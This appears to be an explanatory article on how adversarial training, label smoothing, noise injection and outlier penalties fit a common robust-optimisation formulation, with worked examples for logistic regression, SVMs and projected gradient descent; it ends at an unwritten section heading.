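# How adversarial training relates to label smoothing, noise injection and outlier penalties

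## Background: four ways of altering the training data

Adversarial training, label smoothing, noise injection and outlier penalties are four ways of altering the data used to train a neural network. Adversarial training and noise injection alter the inputs, label smoothing alters the labels, and an outlier penalty alters how much each example counts. Researchers developed these methods largely independently, each for its own practical problem. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of such methods fits one formula, in which training either uses a single altered version of the data or considers a set of altered versions and uses the worst or the best of them. If two methods are mathematically equivalent, a practitioner could use whichever needs less computation, provided that the resulting networks also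 behave alike.

### Classifiers, losses and ordinary training

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of K labels. A neural network does this by way of scores. It computes one score zₖ for each class k, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

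Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change them.

Training needs a number that measures how wrong those probabilities are. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

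−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

where q is the target, a distribution over the K classes, and the logarithm is natural. An ordinary label is certain, so q puts 1 on the recorded class y and 0 on every other class. Practitioners call this a one-hot label. The sum then shrinks to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class y. With the three logits above, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is the right one and about 2.41 if the third is. The general form with q is still worth keeping in mind, because label smoothing changes q and nothing else.

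Ideally, training would minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution that the data come from. Nobody knows that distribution. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way of training, instead minimises the average loss on the n observed examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss. ERM treats the observed data as if they were the true distribution, assigning probability 1/n to each recorded example and zero to everything else.

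Hanselle and colleagues give several reasons why ERM can go wrong. When data are scarce, it gives no weight to regions of the input space that went unobserved only by chance. Some records may be wrong because of measurement noise or annotators' mistakes. The data the model receives in use may also differ from the training data, either because conditions have shifted or because someone is attacking the model. Noise injection is a response to scarce data, outlier penalties to wrong records, and adversarial training to attacks. Label smoothing is harder to place because Hanselle and colleagues treat it as a response to unreliable labels, while the paper that introduced it proposed it as a remedy for overconfident networks.

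### Where the four methods came from

Noise injection is the oldest of the four methods. Koistinen and Holmström (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*, described it as a way of making artificial training examples by adding random noise to real ones. The aim was better generalisation, meaning performance on data that the network has not seen. When Bishop (1995) published *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, the benefit was already well known, and the open question was what kind of penalty on the network would have the same effect. The survey *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) also covers noise added to a network's weights or internal signals. Here the term means noise added only to the inputs. The label stays the same, and the example receives new random noise each time it comes up in training.

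Adversarial training began with a discovery about image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, networks still labelled about half correctly, while adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

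The same team mixed adversarial examples into the training data and modestly improved ordinary accuracy, but finding each example required a slow search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) made the idea practical with the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every coordinate of the input by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. They trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on altered inputs, and the error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

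Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the mix. Their objective replaces the loss at each recorded input with the highest loss anywhere in a permitted set around it:

minimise over θ: the average over examples of max ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), with δ in the permitted set

They trace min-max problems of this type back through robust optimisation to Wald. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, had already linked adversarial training to robust optimisation. From here on, "adversarial training" means this pure worst-case version. Finding the true maximum for a deep network is generally infeasible, so practitioners approximate it with one or more gradient steps.

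Label smoothing comes from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper mainly about the design of image-recognition networks. With a one-hot label, cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the right class has probability exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. Training therefore keeps pushing the right class's logit further above the others long after the answer is correct. According to the paper, the network may overfit, and the large gaps between logits leave it less able to adapt. Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the recorded class and spreads it across the classes, so that extreme predictions increase the loss. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this cut the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, a small gain for almost no extra effort. Label smoothing was used against adversarial attacks only later.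 Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) with first noticing that it could help against them.

Outlier penalties, the newest of the four, reduce the influence of bad records. ERM gives each of N records a weight of 1/N. Anyone who knew which records were wrong would set their weights to zero and share that weight among the rest. In practice nobody knows, so the method treats high loss as a sign of a bad record. During training it may move weight from records with high loss to records with low loss, with a penalty of γ per unit of weight moved, so moving weight is worthwhile only when the gap in loss exceeds γ. *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* (2022) supplied the underlying technique and tested it on handwritten digits with many false labels. It clearly outperformed ERM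 when half or more of the labels were false, but had no advantage when few were. Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, developed the technique into a method for neural networks. The main advantage they claim is that it doesn't need a set of records known to be clean, as some earlier reweighting methods did.

A high loss may mean that the label is wrong or that the example is difficult, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

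### Two conventions for label smoothing

Papers on label smoothing use two conventions for distributing a share α of the probability, and the same α gives different values in each. The K convention spreads α evenly over all K classes, including the recorded one, so the recorded class ends up with 1 − α + α/K and every other class with α/K. The K−1 convention spreads α evenly over only the wrong classes, so the recorded class keeps 1 − α and each wrong class gets α/(K−1).

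The 2015 paper used the K convention with α = 0.1. More recent works such as *MaxSup* (2025) and *probly* (2026) also use the K convention, and *probly*'s benchmark keeps α = 0.1. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) instead presents the K−1 convention as standard label smoothing. The targets at α = 0.1 are as follows.

| Number of classes | Recorded class, K convention | Each wrong class, K convention | Recorded class, K−1 convention | Each wrong class, K−1 convention |
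|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0111 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.0001001 |

The choice of convention hardly matters with a thousand classes, but with two, the same α smooths twice as strongly in the K−1 convention. Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2020), in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing*, show that a share α in the K convention equals a share of α(K−1)/K in the K−1 convention. The recorded class stays the most probable for any α below 1 in the K convention, but only for α below (K−1)/K in the K−1 convention, which is one half for two classes. From here on, α follows the K convention unless otherwise noted.

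### Measuring changes, and choosing among them

Limiting how far an input may move requires a measure of distance, and the result depends on the measure chosen. A norm measures the size of a vector. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. Under these norms, the vector (3, −4) has size 7, 5 and 4. An ℓ∞ limit of ε on an image allows every pixel to change by up to ε at the same time, while an ℓ1 limit of ε caps the total change over all pixels.

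Suppose now that a model's score is linear in its input, so that a change δ in the input changes the score by v·δ, the sum of the products of matching entries of v and δ. How much can a change of size one do? The answer is the dual norm of v:

dual norm of v = the maximum of v·δ over all δ of size at most 1

Suppose v = (3, −4) and the change δ has an ℓ∞ limit of 1. The best δ moves each coordinate by the full amount in the direction that helps, so δ = (1, −1), which changes the score by 3 + 4 = 7. This is the ℓ1 norm of v, and the same reasoning works for any vector, so the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ1 limit of 1, the best δ changes only the coordinate where v has its largest entry in absolute value, which gives 4, the ℓ∞ norm of v. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1, the best δ points along v and gives 5, the ℓ2 norm of v.

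Goodfellow and colleagues used the ℓ∞ case to explain why imperceptible changes do so much harm. If v has n entries of average magnitude m, changing each coordinate by at most ε can move the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

A limit on size defines a set of permitted changes to an example, and training has to reduce the losses across that set to a single number. Three permitted versions of an example might have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. The worst case is then 1.1, the best case is 0.2, and the average is 0.6 if the versions are equally likely. Only the average requires a probability for each version. The average never exceeds the worst case, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues could describe adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under random noise confined to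 the same limits.

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst-case perturbation of each input, while noise injection minimizes the average loss over random perturbations. An outlier penalty chooses the weighting of the examples that gives the lowest loss, plus a penalty for changing the weights. Label smoothing replaces each label with a fixed, softened target, which can also be read as an average over labels that are occasionally replaced at random. When an example is mislabelled, adversarial training raises its loss further and trains the model to reduce it, whereas an outlier penalty can lower the example's weight so that the model need not fit it.

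### A running example

A very small model is enough to compare the methods by hand. It has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Its only score is w·x, where w is a weight vector and x is the input, with no constant (intercept) added. The probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), which is what softmax gives for two classes with logits w·x and 0.

The margin is the score times the true label, y(w·x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. Cross-entropy for this model depends only on the margin and equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), the logistic loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same kind of model because the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst change within an ℓ∞ limit when the score is linear, but only an approximation in a deep network.

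Let the weights be w = (2, −1), the input x = (1, 1) and the label +1. The weights stay fixed, so any difference in the loss comes from a change to the data. The score is 2 − 1 = 1, the margin is also 1, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^−1) = 0.313.

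## The common formulation and the kinds of equivalence

ERM minimises the average loss over the observed data. Hanselle and colleagues keep the average but let it run over other distributions too. Their general objective is

minimise over h: Φ, over all Q in U(P_ref), of E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Here h is the model, and E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)] is its expected loss on examples drawn from a distribution Q. P_ref is the reference distribution, and U(P_ref) is the ambiguity set around it. Each Q in this set gives an expected loss for h. The disambiguation rule Φ reduces these losses to a single number, and h is trained to minimize that number.

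### The three choices

The formulation starts from a reference distribution, which may be the observed data or a smoothed version of them, such as one that replaces each recorded input with many slightly noisy copies.

The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a radius ϱ of the reference distribution:

U(P_ref) = {Q : Δ(Q, P_ref) ≤ ϱ}

where Δ is some measure of distance between distributions. A radius of zero leaves only the reference distribution in the set. The choice of Δ matters as much as the radius, because it determines which alterations the set contains. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points, and it is infinite if Q gives any probability to a point that has none under P_ref. A KL ball around the observed data therefore contains only reweightings of the records. The Wasserstein distance measures how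 far probability has to move, so a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with new points. In the running example, a KL ball can include a distribution that gives the input (1, 1) more weight, but only a Wasserstein ball can include one that moves it to (0.9, 1.1). Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, rule out KL and similar divergences as a basis for adversarial robustness for exactly this reason.

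The disambiguation rule is usually the worst case or the best case. Hanselle and colleagues recommend the worst case when the data may shift after training, and the best case when the records may already contain errors that training could correct. Much older statistical methods involve the same choice. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) compares two ways of fitting a linear regression when the inputs are uncertain. One protects against the change to the inputs that most increases the error. The other, which includes the classical method of total least squares, finds the change that most reduces the error and fits the model to the changed inputs. Probabilistically robust learning, which Hanselle and colleagues discuss, falls between the worst and best cases. It ignores a chosen fraction of the most harmful perturbations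 and takes the worst of the rest.

### Where each method fits

| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Disambiguation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Observed data | The reference distribution only | None needed |
| Noise injection | Observed data with noise around each input | The reference distribution only | None needed |
| Label smoothing | Observed data with softened labels | The reference distribution only | None needed |
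| Adversarial training | Observed data | All distributions that move each input by at most ε and leave the labels alone | Worst case |
| DRO | Observed data | All distributions within radius ϱ under a chosen distance | Worst case |
| DFO | Observed data | All distributions within radius ϱ under a chosen distance | Best case |

An outlier penalty is close to DFO, but it puts a price on moving weight instead of setting a fixed radius.

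For noise injection and label smoothing, the set in the formula has only one member. The maximum and minimum of a single number are the same, so Φ has no effect and training optimises only the model. Label smoothing fixes every softened target before training starts, and noise injection draws its noise from a distribution that is also fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the model.

Adversarial training has a real inner maximum. With the weights (2, −1) of the running example, the most harmful change within an ℓ∞ limit of ε is (−ε, +ε), because it lowers the score as much as possible. If training changes the weights to (2, 1), the most harmful change becomes (−ε, −ε). The altered data therefore depend on the current model, and training has to search for them again after every update. This search slows training. In *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) found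 that adversarial training with seven attack steps per image took ten times as long as ordinary training for one pass over CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Hanselle and colleagues leave adversarial training out of their table of methods and describe it in an appendix as a special case of Wasserstein DRO. Whether this description is exact depends on the kind of Wasserstein distance. The most common kind limits the average distance that probability moves. With ten records and a radius of 0.1, it would allow one record to move by 1 if the other nine do not move. Adversarial training allows no record to move by more than ε, which matches the ∞-Wasserstein distance because that distance limits the largest movement. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the objective of adversarial training equals the worst expected loss over an ∞-Wasserstein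 ball of radius ε, provided that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. With the other Wasserstein distances and the same radius, the worst expected loss is at least as high as in adversarial training.

In the adversarial row, a distance between whole examples could allow the adversary to change labels as well as inputs, so *Adversarial flows* (2024) uses a transport cost that is infinite whenever a label changes. The literature also contains many definitions of adversarial risk. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) found subtle differences between them and a lack of rigour in some.

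*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses the link to DRO to defend against an attacker who tampers with the training data. If the attacker moves each input by at most ε, the original data lie inside the ∞-Wasserstein ball around the altered data. Adversarial training on the altered data therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss on the original data.

### Other unifications

Chapelle and colleagues proposed vicinal risk minimisation in 2000. It replaces each record with a distribution over its vicinity and minimises the average loss under these distributions. In the general objective, it always uses a one-member set. Noise injection is the original example. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples*, proved that label smoothing is another example, in which the vicinity varies the labels but not the inputs. The proof relies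 on cross-entropy being linear in the target, which makes the average loss over randomly changed labels equal to the loss on the average label. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and of their labels, varies both inputs and labels.

Cheng and colleagues extended this framework to include adversarial training. They write every method as a cross-entropy loss on an altered example (x̃, ỹ), with optional functions that transform the label and the model's output. In noise injection, x̃ is a random draw around x, while in adversarial training it is the output of a gradient-based attack on x. The attack's output depends on the model, so the vicinity changes during training. The inner maximization also remains, although the shared notation doesn't show it.

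Like adversarial training, SPROUT has an inner maximum. It draws softened labels from a probability distribution whose parameters β, one for each class, are shared by all examples. Each training step adjusts the model to lower the loss and adjusts β to raise it. SPROUT searches for the worst way to soften labels across the whole dataset, while adversarial training searches for the worst change to each input separately. Updating β takes only one extra gradient computation per step, so SPROUT needs much less computation than a multi-step attack. Uniform label smoothing is the special case in which β stays fixed and equal for all classes.

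Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, cover only changes to inputs, but they connect the average with the worst case more directly. Where adversarial training looks for the worst change δ, they look for the worst distribution λ over changes:

minimise over θ: the average over examples of max over λ of E_λ[ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

Noise injection fixes λ in advance. Robey and colleagues derive a formula for the best λ, under which the probability of a change is proportional to how far its loss exceeds a threshold μ. Changes with a loss below μ get zero probability.

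Raising the threshold moves training from uniform noise to adversarial training. One example from the background section has three permitted versions, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. A threshold far below zero makes the three almost equally likely, so the expected loss is close to their plain average of 0.6. A threshold of 0 makes the probabilities proportional to the losses and raises the expected loss to 0.83. At a threshold of 0.4, the expected loss is about 1.03. From 0.5 upwards, only the worst version has any probability, so the expected loss is 1.1.

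The problem that Robey and colleagues call equivalent to adversarial training is strictly equivalent only in a limit. Real perturbations form a continuous range. If the loss has a single peak in that range, any spread-out distribution λ also covers points below the peak, so its expected loss is less than the maximum. The expected loss approaches the maximum only as λ narrows to the worst perturbation.

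*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) combines two kinds of DRO. Divergence-based methods change how likely each outcome is, and Wasserstein methods change the outcomes themselves. The paper attaches a weight w to every outcome v and lets an adversary change both, with a penalty for each change, provided that the weights still average 1. For example, three equally likely records might get weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The adversary maximises the expected value of w times the loss at v. If the penalty for moving an outcome is infinite, only the weights can change and the result is divergence-based DRO. If the penalty for changing a weight is infinite, the result is Wasserstein DRO.

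The framework also includes Sinkhorn DRO, a variant of Wasserstein DRO that favours spread-out movements of probability. The adversary starts with a cloud of copies around each record and reweights the copies without changing the record's total weight. If movement is penalised by squared distance and the base measure is flat, the cloud is Gaussian noise. With no budget for reweighting, the result is then plain noise injection, and a larger budget lets the adversary shift weight towards the most harmful copies. Robey and colleagues describe a similar range, but Blanchet and colleagues derive theirs from DRO. Blanchet and colleagues' framework covers only the worst case, so it excludes DFO and outlier penalties.

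Birrell and Shen study a closely related formulation, which also combines moving examples with reweighting them, and ask how much a finite dataset reveals about the worst case under the true distribution. For the part of their theory that only moves examples, they prove that the lowest achievable worst-case loss on n records exceeds its true counterpart by 2Dₙ + t or more with probability at most

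exp(−2nt²/β²)

and the same bound holds for falling short. Here t is any positive number, β is an upper limit on the loss (unrelated to SPROUT's β), and Dₙ measures how flexible the class of models is. With n = 1,000, β = 1 and t = 0.05, the probability is about 0.7%. Under suitable conditions Dₙ shrinks to zero as the data grow, but for large neural networks it may be too big for the bound to be useful. The results cover ordinary adversarial training and softer versions in which an input may leave its permitted set at a price. They also cover methods that add reweighting, though only for classification.

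### A scale of equivalence

Two methods can fit the same formula without being equivalent. ERM and adversarial training both fit the objective of Hanselle and colleagues, but they produce very different networks. A claim that one method "is" another therefore needs to state the grade of equivalence, and four grades are enough for the claims in this literature.

The strongest kind of equivalence is exact equality, where two objectives have the same value for every setting of the model's parameters. For a linear model with squared loss, Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each input coordinate adds exactly σ² times the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights to the expected loss, so a penalty on the weights can replace the noise. With weights (2, −1) and σ = 0.1, the noise adds 0.05 to the expected loss on every example.

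Two methods have the same solution family if they reach the same trained models once the strength of one is retuned, even if their objectives differ. For a linear least-squares model with an intercept, Hanselle and colleagues show that Mixup followed by noise injection gives the same solution as noise injection alone at a higher variance. If Mixup chooses its blending proportion uniformly between 0 and 1, the required variance is 1.5 times as large. Comparing such methods at the same nominal strength would show a difference that disappears with tuning.

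First-order agreement means that two objectives differ only by terms that shrink faster than the perturbation does. With the weights (2, −1) again, but now with squared loss, the input (1, 2) and the label +1, the score is 0 and the ordinary loss is 1. An ℓ∞ change of size ε can push the score away from the label by 3ε, so the worst-case loss is (1 + 3ε)² = 1 + 6ε + 9ε². Penalizing the size of the loss gradient instead gives 1 + 6ε. The gap of 9ε² is 0.09 at ε = 0.1 and 0.0009 at ε = 0.01, so the penalty is a useful approximation for small perturbations but can be inaccurate for large ones.

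Similarity of effect is the weakest grade of equivalence. Two methods are similar in this sense when they change a model in the same general direction but no retuning makes them coincide. In linear least squares, label smoothing and noise injection are easy to confuse if one sees only that both shrink the weights, but they shrink them differently. Label smoothing with α = 0.2 multiplies every weight by 0.8. Noise of variance 1 multiplies the weight on an input of variance 4 by 0.8 and the weight on an uncorrelated input of variance 1 by 0.5.

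Papers often support a claimed connection with an upper bound, which alone justifies at most this lowest grade. Guo and colleagues, for example, start from an average over altered labels, which is hard to compute, and train on the worst case instead. Reducing the worst case also limits the average, but the two objectives can still favour different models because a change that improves the average may not improve the worst case.

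Whether two methods are equivalent, and how closely, depends on the model and the loss. Hanselle and colleagues show that Mixup on its own leaves the solution of linear least squares unchanged but can change it if the loss is cross-entropy or the model uses the square of the input. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that worst-case training and penalties are also equivalent only in some cases. Suppose an adversary may change the column of values for each input feature by a vector of ℓ2 length at most λ. The worst-case ℓ2 length of the regression errors then equals their ordinary length plus λ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The equality is exact because the adversary's limit and the regression errors are both measured in ℓ2 length. For other combinations of limit and error measure, training against the worst case is in general not the same as adding a penalty.

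## Adversarial training as the worst case over inputs

The min-max objective of adversarial training, written out for n examples, is

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where each δᵢ has size at most ε

Mądry and colleagues value this objective because keeping it low guarantees protection against every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a linear model, the inner maximum has an exact formula that contains a norm of the weights. Adversarial training therefore resembles regularisation, which adds a penalty on the model to the training loss. How close the resemblance is depends on the loss, the data and whether each example has its own limit.

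### Approximating the inner maximum

In a deep network the inner maximum has no formula. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small version of the fast gradient sign step. For an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start at the recorded input, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
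3. Move every coordinate by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a coordinate is now more than ε from its recorded value, put it back at the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection in step 4, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + η sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; xᵗ, y)))

In the running example, with η = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, PGD moves the input from (1, 1) to (0.96, 1.04) and then to (0.92, 1.08). The third step overshoots to (0.88, 1.12), and the projection returns it to (0.9, 1.1), where it stays. A single step of 0.1 would have reached the same point, because the gradient of a linear score always has the same direction. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes as the input moves, so several small steps can find a higher loss than one large step.

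Training then updates θ with the gradient of the loss at the attacked input, treating that input as a constant even though it depends on θ. This gives the exact gradient of the worst-case loss if the attack has found a unique maximum, because a small change in θ can shift the worst input only along the edge of the permitted set, and at the maximum the loss is flat in those directions.

An attack that comes close to the maximum may still produce a training gradient far from any correct one, as Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) show with an example in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*. They replace the maximum with a smooth substitute, μ times the logarithm of the average of exp(loss/μ) over the permitted changes. The substitute is close to the average loss when μ is large and to the worst loss when μ is small. For the losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 used earlier, it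 equals 0.67 at μ = 1 and 0.99 at μ = 0.1.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the maximum. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for such networks, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that always succeeds.

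The practical evidence is more encouraging. Mądry and colleagues took images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points would be, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Much higher maxima could still exist, though gradient-based attacks would have trouble finding them. Networks trained with PGD stayed more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks the team tried.

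### Linear models: a norm inside the loss

For a linear score w·x, a change δ turns the margin y(w·x) into y(w·x) + y(w·δ). Write ‖w‖∗ for the dual norm of w. By the definition of the dual norm, a change of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖∗, and some change achieves this. The logistic loss rises as the margin falls, so the same change also causes the highest loss:

max over δ of ℓ(w; x + δ, y) = log(1 + exp(−(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗)))

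This equality is exact for every w. The right-hand side is convex in the weights, so a standard solver can minimise it directly and training needs no attack. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) starts from this formula.

In the running example, the ℓ∞ limit makes ‖w‖∗ the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is 3. With ε = 0.1, the worst change lowers the margin from 1 to 0.7, and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.403. The point that PGD found, (0.9, 1.1), gives the same margin, 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7.

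The norm sits inside the loss function, so its effect depends on the example. With the same weights and limit, the attack lowers every margin by 0.3, but the loss rises by very different amounts:

| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.305 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.403 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0091 | 0.0023 |

A penalty of ε‖w‖∗ outside the loss would add 0.3 in all three rows. Adversarial training instead adds almost nothing for examples that the model already classifies with high confidence.

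The position of the norm also changes which weights minimise the training objective. Suppose that the running example is the only training example and that training can only multiply the weights by a positive factor c. The margin under attack is then 0.7c, so the worst-case loss keeps falling towards zero as c grows, and training never stops enlarging the weights. With the norm outside the loss, the objective is log(1 + e^(−c)) + 0.3c, which is lowest at c ≈ 0.85. Adversarial training can't single out this value at any ε, because its loss always falls as c grows if ε is below 1/3, always rises if ε is above 1/3, and is the same for every c if ε is exactly 1/3.

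### Support vector machines: one budget for all examples

A penalty outside the loss can still be an exact worst case, but against a different adversary. The best-known case is the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(1 − margin, 0). This loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, and it rises by one for each unit that the margin falls below 1. Practitioners normally add a penalty on the norm of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary with a single budget B, so that the sizes of the changes to all m examples together may not exceed B. They prove that

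max over (δ₁, …, δₘ) of Σᵢ hinge(xᵢ + δᵢ) = Σᵢ hinge(xᵢ) + B‖w‖∗

for every weight vector and every intercept, which makes this another exact equality. It requires the hinge loss, a shared budget and data that no linear classifier can separate without error.

The proof relies on the data not being separable, which means that every classifier misclassifies at least one example. The hinge loss on that example rises by one for each unit of lost margin, so an adversary who uses the whole budget on it raises the total loss by B‖w‖∗. Splitting the budget across examples can't raise the total by more, because no example's loss rises faster. Xu and colleagues extend the result to other shared budgets, including one that lets the adversary move only a single example.

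Suppose two examples have margins −1 and 3, again with ‖w‖∗ = 3. Their hinge losses are 2 and 0. An adversary with a shared budget of 0.2 uses all of it on the first example and raises the total loss from 2 to 2.6. If each example instead has its own limit of 0.1, the first loss rises by only 0.3. The second margin falls to 2.7, where the hinge loss is still zero, so the total is 2.3. The total movement is the same in both cases, but with separate limits half of it goes to an example too far from the boundary for its loss to change.

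With separate limits, the worst-case hinge loss is

Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖∗, 0)

The norm is again inside the loss, where it counts once for every example whose margin is below 1 + ε‖w‖∗. Xu and colleagues consider separate limits for each example too conservative. If each of m examples can move by the full budget B, the total movement can reach mB and the effective penalty can reach mB‖w‖∗. Their objection is reasonable for random disturbances, which are unlikely to push every example in its worst direction at once. But an attacker who can alter every input to a deployed model has no shared budget, so separate limits describe that threat better.

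On separable data the penalty is only an upper bound on the worst case. If every margin is far above 1, a small budget leaves all the hinge losses at zero, but the penalty B‖w‖∗ is still positive. Kernel SVMs obtain curved boundaries by mapping the inputs into a larger space of features. With the widely used Gaussian kernel the mapped data are always separable, so Xu and colleagues can offer only the upper bound.

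### Wasserstein-1 DRO for logistic regression

The Wasserstein-1 distance limits the average distance that probability moves, so it too gives the adversary a shared budget. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that for logistic regression the worst expected loss within a radius ϱ is

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ))) + ϱ‖w‖∗

provided that labels can't change and inputs may lie anywhere. The equality holds for separable and non-separable data alike. In the running example with ϱ = 0.1, it gives 0.313 + 0.3 = 0.613, well above the 0.403 of adversarial training.

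Moving the whole record by 0.1 produces only 0.403. A Wasserstein-1 adversary can reach the higher value by leaving most of the record's probability in place and moving a small share very far, as long as the share times the distance stays at 0.1.

| Share of the record that moves | Distance it moves | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.403 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.600 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.612 |

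The logistic loss gets steeper as the margin falls, and its steepness approaches but never reaches one. Moving a small share of the probability mass far onto the wrong side therefore raises the expected loss by almost one per unit of budget. The expected loss approaches 0.613 as that share shrinks to zero, but no distribution attains this value.

In the third row, one hundredth of the record is at (−9, 11). This point may be impossible, for example if the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1. Restricting the adversary to possible inputs can only lower the worst case, so the penalty is then an upper bound. For a bounded input space, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the exact logistic problem as intractable, although a specialised decomposition algorithm can address it.

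They also criticise the condition on labels. A norm penalty corresponds to an adversary who can never change a label, which assumes that every recorded label is right. In their general version, each label change uses κ of the adversary's budget. With κ = 0.2 in the running example, the budget of 0.1 can flip the label on half of the record's probability. The loss under the wrong label is 1.313, exactly 1 higher than under the recorded label, so the worst expected loss becomes 0.813, which the simple norm penalty no longer describes.

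Many practitioners penalise the squared ℓ2 norm instead of the norm itself. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that the squared penalty is not the worst case of any problem of this type. After retuning, however, it gives the same trained models as the plain ℓ2 penalty.

The norms inside and outside the loss protect against different problems, and a model can use both. Selvi and colleagues combine an attacker who moves each input by at most ε with a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius ϱ, which covers the uncertainty from limited data. If labels can't change, the objective is the adversarial loss, with ε‖w‖∗ inside it, plus ϱ times a second norm outside. With ε = ϱ = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the objective in the running example is 0.403 + 0.3 = 0.703.

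The experiments tested the combination on ten standard datasets, training on only 15% of each and attacking the test inputs with ℓ2 changes of 0.05. The combined method had lower average error than adversarial training alone, which did better than ERM. Because the experiments also allowed label changes with a penalty, the improvement can't be attributed to the second norm alone.

### Neural networks: a penalty on the input gradient

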